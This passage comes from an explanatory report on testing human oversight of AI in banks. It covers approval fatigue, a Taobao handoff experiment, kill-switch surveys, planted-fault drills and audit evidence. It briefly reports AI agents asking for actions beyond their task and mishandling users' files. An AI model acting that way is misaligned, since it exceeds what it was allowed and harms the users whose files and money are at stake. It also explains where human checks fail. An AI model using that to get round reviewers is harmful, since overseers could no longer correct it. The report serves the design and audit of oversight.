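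The difference seems to be whether the AI shows people where to look or tells them what to conclude. For the example bank, this means putting the current fee table beside the AI's answer and hiding the automated grader's mark until the reviewer has decided. The order in which people read may matter too. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the people least misled by planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully before starting, while the most misled kept going back to the model's replies.

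### Approval at high volume

Having people approve an AI's actions one by one is a weak safeguard, though it can be better than setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent asks to do more than its task requires. People who approved actions individually allowed 40% of the excessive ones they were shown. Even so, in the initial sample of 94 people, individual approval blocked 25 percentage points more of the excessive actions than rules users had written beforehand. People can apparently see problems in a specific action that they wouldn't have thought to prohibit.

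The advantage probably shrinks as approval requests pile up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard this "approval fatigue" as a core weakness.

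*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer in the second system may be approving everything by the three-hundredth request, even though that system looks safer. This result comes from a model of fatigue with no human participants, so a bank can't use it to determine how many requests its own staff can review reliably. The bank has to find that limit by measuring how often its staff catch wrong proposals at different volumes.

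Doctors who answer patients' messages have behaved differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors and other clinicians used few of the AI-written drafts hospitals offered them, and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, which gave them something obvious to change, and the clinician was sending the message to a patient. Bank staff who send AI-suggested replies may be similarly careful while the drafts are clumsy, but they will have less reason to read them closely as the drafts improve.

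### Noticing and still acting too late

The best evidence on timing comes from a customer-service experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that collected the 695 failures) reports the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled simple requests, while the others answered every chat themselves.

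An algorithm monitored the AI agent's chats and alerted the worker to step in when the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over before any alert. The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| Who called in the worker | Chats | Length | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
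|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, request beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm, customer frustrated | 954 | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 percentage points more |
| The worker, before any alert | 1,362 | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Nobody | 3,874 | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Human oversight worked well for requests that the agent couldn't handle, because the algorithm alerted the worker early, but it worked badly for frustrated customers. Those alerts usually came after the chat had been going wrong for a while, and the workers then made less effort, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions than in other takeovers. The researchers think the workers saw these chats as too far gone to fix.

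This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of a late takeover. It sets frustrated customers against customers in general, and some of the frustrated ones would have given anyone a low rating. The workers' pay for the agent's chats also depended on volume, apparently without the quality bonus they earned elsewhere, although this applied to all four groups. The experiment still gives banks a reason to record how many messages a customer sent before the handoff, as well as whether the handoff happened.

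Cases where people notice a fault but do not act are harder to study, because people who say nothing leave no record. The four programmers who recognised a fault but did not fix it had tried to, so they did act. The RAD Group asked workers how often they stepped in when they saw something unsafe, but no comparable figure seems to exist for staff who supervise AI. A bank can get one by running a drill and asking afterwards who had seen the fault.

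### How banks rate themselves

The most quoted figure on banks' readiness comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals. In the survey, 34% named kill-switch protocols as their bank's least prepared area and 38% named reporting to regulators. Respondents could choose only one of four answers, and the other 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

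The 72% in the American Banker headline is the sum of the 38% who chose reporting as their bank's weakest area and the 34% who chose kill switches. Those who chose reporting indicated only that it was weaker than their bank's kill switches. The true share of banks without kill switches could be lower than 34%, because a bank that is excellent in all four areas still has a weakest one, or higher, because a bank with no kill switch might have even weaker reporting. The percentages also count people, several of whom may work at the same bank.

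In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that the 34% had said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", although the question hadn't asked whether they were. The company sells compliance services, so it gains if banks feel unprepared. The answers may still be true, and it would be surprising if most banks had practised stopping a system they had only just introduced. But the survey can't settle the matter. It would have been more useful to ask when the bank last stopped a live AI system and how long it took.

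In the same survey, 34% of respondents named automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, as the greatest human risk to AI safety at their bank. This figure reflects opinion, but the experiments support the concern.

### A programme of tests

Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that "a kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control." The people who use the switch need to be tested in production too. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

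| Test | How often | What it measures | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the review queue | Daily | Share of faults caught, false alarms | Leave them out of the day's error count |
| Unannounced drill | Every three months | Every stage from the first wrong answer to a human reply | One person can call it off at any moment |
| Real partial stop | Every three months | Time to take effect, customers' waits | Begin with a topic that staff can absorb |
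| Out-of-hours call | Monthly | Time to answer, log in and switch off | Use a test topic that no customer sees |
| Vendor-side stop | Twice a year | Time from request to effect | Include an evening or a weekend |

The frequencies are a judgement, and a bank should repeat the relevant tests after a new model, tool or supplier.

To test reviewers with planted faults, the bank takes real conversations from previous weeks, changes a detail in each, such as a fee or a deadline, and puts them in the reviewer's queue. Two a day would give the example bank 60 a month. If reviewers caught 45 of them, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The earlier calculation for the triggers assumed that reviewers notice every error. At a 75% catch rate, the trigger of three errors detects the general fault on its first day 58% of the time instead of 76%.

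Planted faults also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. If so, reviewers will catch a larger share of faults during the test than they would without planted faults, and the bank should keep planting them. Some of the altered conversations should look odd but be correct, or a reviewer could score 100% by flagging everything. For payments that need approval, the bank can propose incorrect payments from test accounts and have the payment system block them even if the employee approves them.

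An unannounced drill tests every step from noticing a fault to stopping the system, including whether staff report what they see. Staff should know that drills happen, though not when, and the bank shouldn't use the results to rate individuals. A reprimand after a drill would make staff fear the next real fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers train on cases known to be wrong and that overriding the system should not harm their careers.

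**A real partial stop** shows whether the control works on live traffic. Switching off transfers abroad for half an hour would send the example bank's staff 18 extra contacts, and they have room for 35. The tester should ask questions on every channel, because a setting that changes in the app may not change on the phone line. A full stop is much riskier to practise, so the bank could rehearse it in the last few minutes of the day, once the fallback is running.

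**The out-of-hours call** takes little effort to run. Someone rings the duty officer at three in the morning and asks them to switch off a test topic. The bank records when the officer answers, logs in and completes the stop, and whether the call moves to the deputy after five minutes. The test can't show whether anyone would have noticed a fault at that hour, when nobody at the example bank is watching the system.

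**To test a vendor-side stop**, the bank asks the supplier of its phone assistant to switch off one topic and hand over the open calls, then compares how long this takes with the maximum in the contract. The bank should also test the part it controls by sending a few test calls to staff and revoking a test key. If the supplier needs two hours on a Saturday, the bank's own routing rule is the only quick way to stop the assistant.

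### One drill at the example bank

The bank in this example is invented, as are the drill's times and results. From 14:00 on a Thursday, the AI quotes last year's transfer fee, but only to test accounts. Testers posing as customers ask about the fee and then ask to speak to a person. One of them reaches a different employee every two and a half minutes, the same rate at which the AI normally hands over conversations on this topic (24 an hour).

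In a real fault, everyone who asks about a transfer abroad could read the wrong fee. These customers make up one in twenty of the bank's 1,200 contacts an hour, so each minute of delay exposes one more customer.

The tenth employee reports the fault at 14:25. The team leader is on another call and doesn't respond, so the software automatically switches the topic off three minutes later. The app and website pick up the new setting within a minute. The phone assistant, which takes a quarter of the contacts, has its own copy of the setting and keeps quoting the old fee until an engineer corrects it at 14:41. Four real customers are discussing transfers in the app or on the website when the software switches the topic off, and the last of them gets a reply from an employee at 14:36.

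| Interval | From | To | Customers a real fault would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To notice and report | 14:00 | 14:25 | 25 |
| To decide | 14:25 | 14:28 | 3 |
| To take effect in the app and on the website | 14:28 | 14:29 | 1 |
| To take effect on the phone | 14:29 | 14:41 | 3 |
| To reach a human | 14:29 | 14:36 | None new; 4 waiting |
| Total | | | 32 |

Almost four-fifths of the affected customers encountered the fault before anyone reported it. Making the switch in the app twice as fast would have reduced the number affected by only about 0.5. The bank learns more by asking the first nine employees what they saw. Six hadn't noticed that the fee was wrong. The other three had corrected it for the customer without reporting it, the earliest at 14:05. If she had reported it then, the fault would have affected 12 customers instead of 32.

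The six need the current fee on their screens. The three need a quicker way to report, and a button beside the conversation might be enough. The drill also revealed that the phone assistant has a separate setting, which nobody would have found by reading the stop procedure.

A single drill is weak evidence of how long staff take to notice a fault. If each employee has a one in ten chance of reporting the fault, the average time to a report is 25 minutes, but about one drill in eight will take more than 50 minutes. The bank should compare several drills before concluding that its staff have improved. The time a stop takes to take effect varies much less, so a single bad result is enough reason to make repairs immediately.

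### What an auditor should ask to see

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for auditing AI agents in finance. Mike Hsu used to head the OCC. Under the proposal, a bank states what an agent may do, how independently, in what setting and under which controls, and backs each statement with evidence.

The paper sets out three levels of evidence for a control. At the lowest, the bank only asserts that the control exists. At the second, the bank has tested it, and at the highest, an independent assessor has tested it. The overall rating is the same as the weakest part's rating, so an independently tested kill switch can't make up for an untested approval process. The paper is a working draft and reports no results from banks that have tried the method.

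Under its criteria, a system counts as one in which people approve every material action only if the records show them taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If they accept everything by reflex, the auditor should classify the system as one that acts by itself, whatever its settings. This test is especially useful because it gives auditors a way to check for the nominal approval that the OCC warns about.

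| Ask to see | Convincing evidence | Sign of a control that exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| The stop control | The team leader on shift logs in and switches off a test topic | A screenshot, or a login that only an engineer has |
| The stop log | Times that match the software's records; some mistaken stops | No stops, reports or drills in a year |
| Approval records | Enough time to read; edits and rejections; planted errors caught | Nearly every approval within a few seconds |
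| Drill results | Failures, repairs and a second test | Every drill announced, and every drill passed |
| The duty rota | The auditor rings the number and the right person answers | The names of people who have left |
| The supplier's stop | A measured time within the contract's limit | A clause that nobody has ever used |
| The fallback | Staff have served real customers with it | Managers who say the AI is too important to switch off |

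Even without a fault, the example bank's three-error trigger should go off by chance about three times a year. The probability that it never goes off in a whole year is only about 5%, so an auditor who finds an empty stop log for a year should suspect that reviewers are missing errors or calling them minor.

A rejection rate of zero in the approval records might mean that employees aren't reading the AI's proposals, or that the AI proposed nothing wrong. Planting errors among the proposals shows whether employees are reading them. For handoffs, Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long the employee takes to acknowledge the case and to gain real control of it, what information the employee receives, and what the AI does in the meantime. If an employee clicks "accept" in five seconds and then spends four minutes reading the transcript, the acknowledgement time alone understates how long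 the customer waits for help.

#### Checklists and experiments

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be effective, but regulators have no agreed way of testing whether it is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to record, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether overseers know about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

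Checklists take little effort, but a bank can pass one with oversight that doesn't work. In the programming experiment, all 36 participants had been told that the automatic checks were incomplete, which would have satisfied a checklist item about awareness, but they still missed most of the hidden faults. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need people who know how to design them, and the results may not apply to another task or team. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

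Most service chatbots fall outside these requirements, but the same division of work suits a bank. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the stop control exists, that the contract lets the bank use it and that the rota is current. Whether reviewers notice a wrong fee depends on their behaviour, which the example bank already tests in a small, continuous experiment by planting 60 faults a month. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The bank can guard against this by writing down, before the first test, what catch rate and stopping time it will accept.
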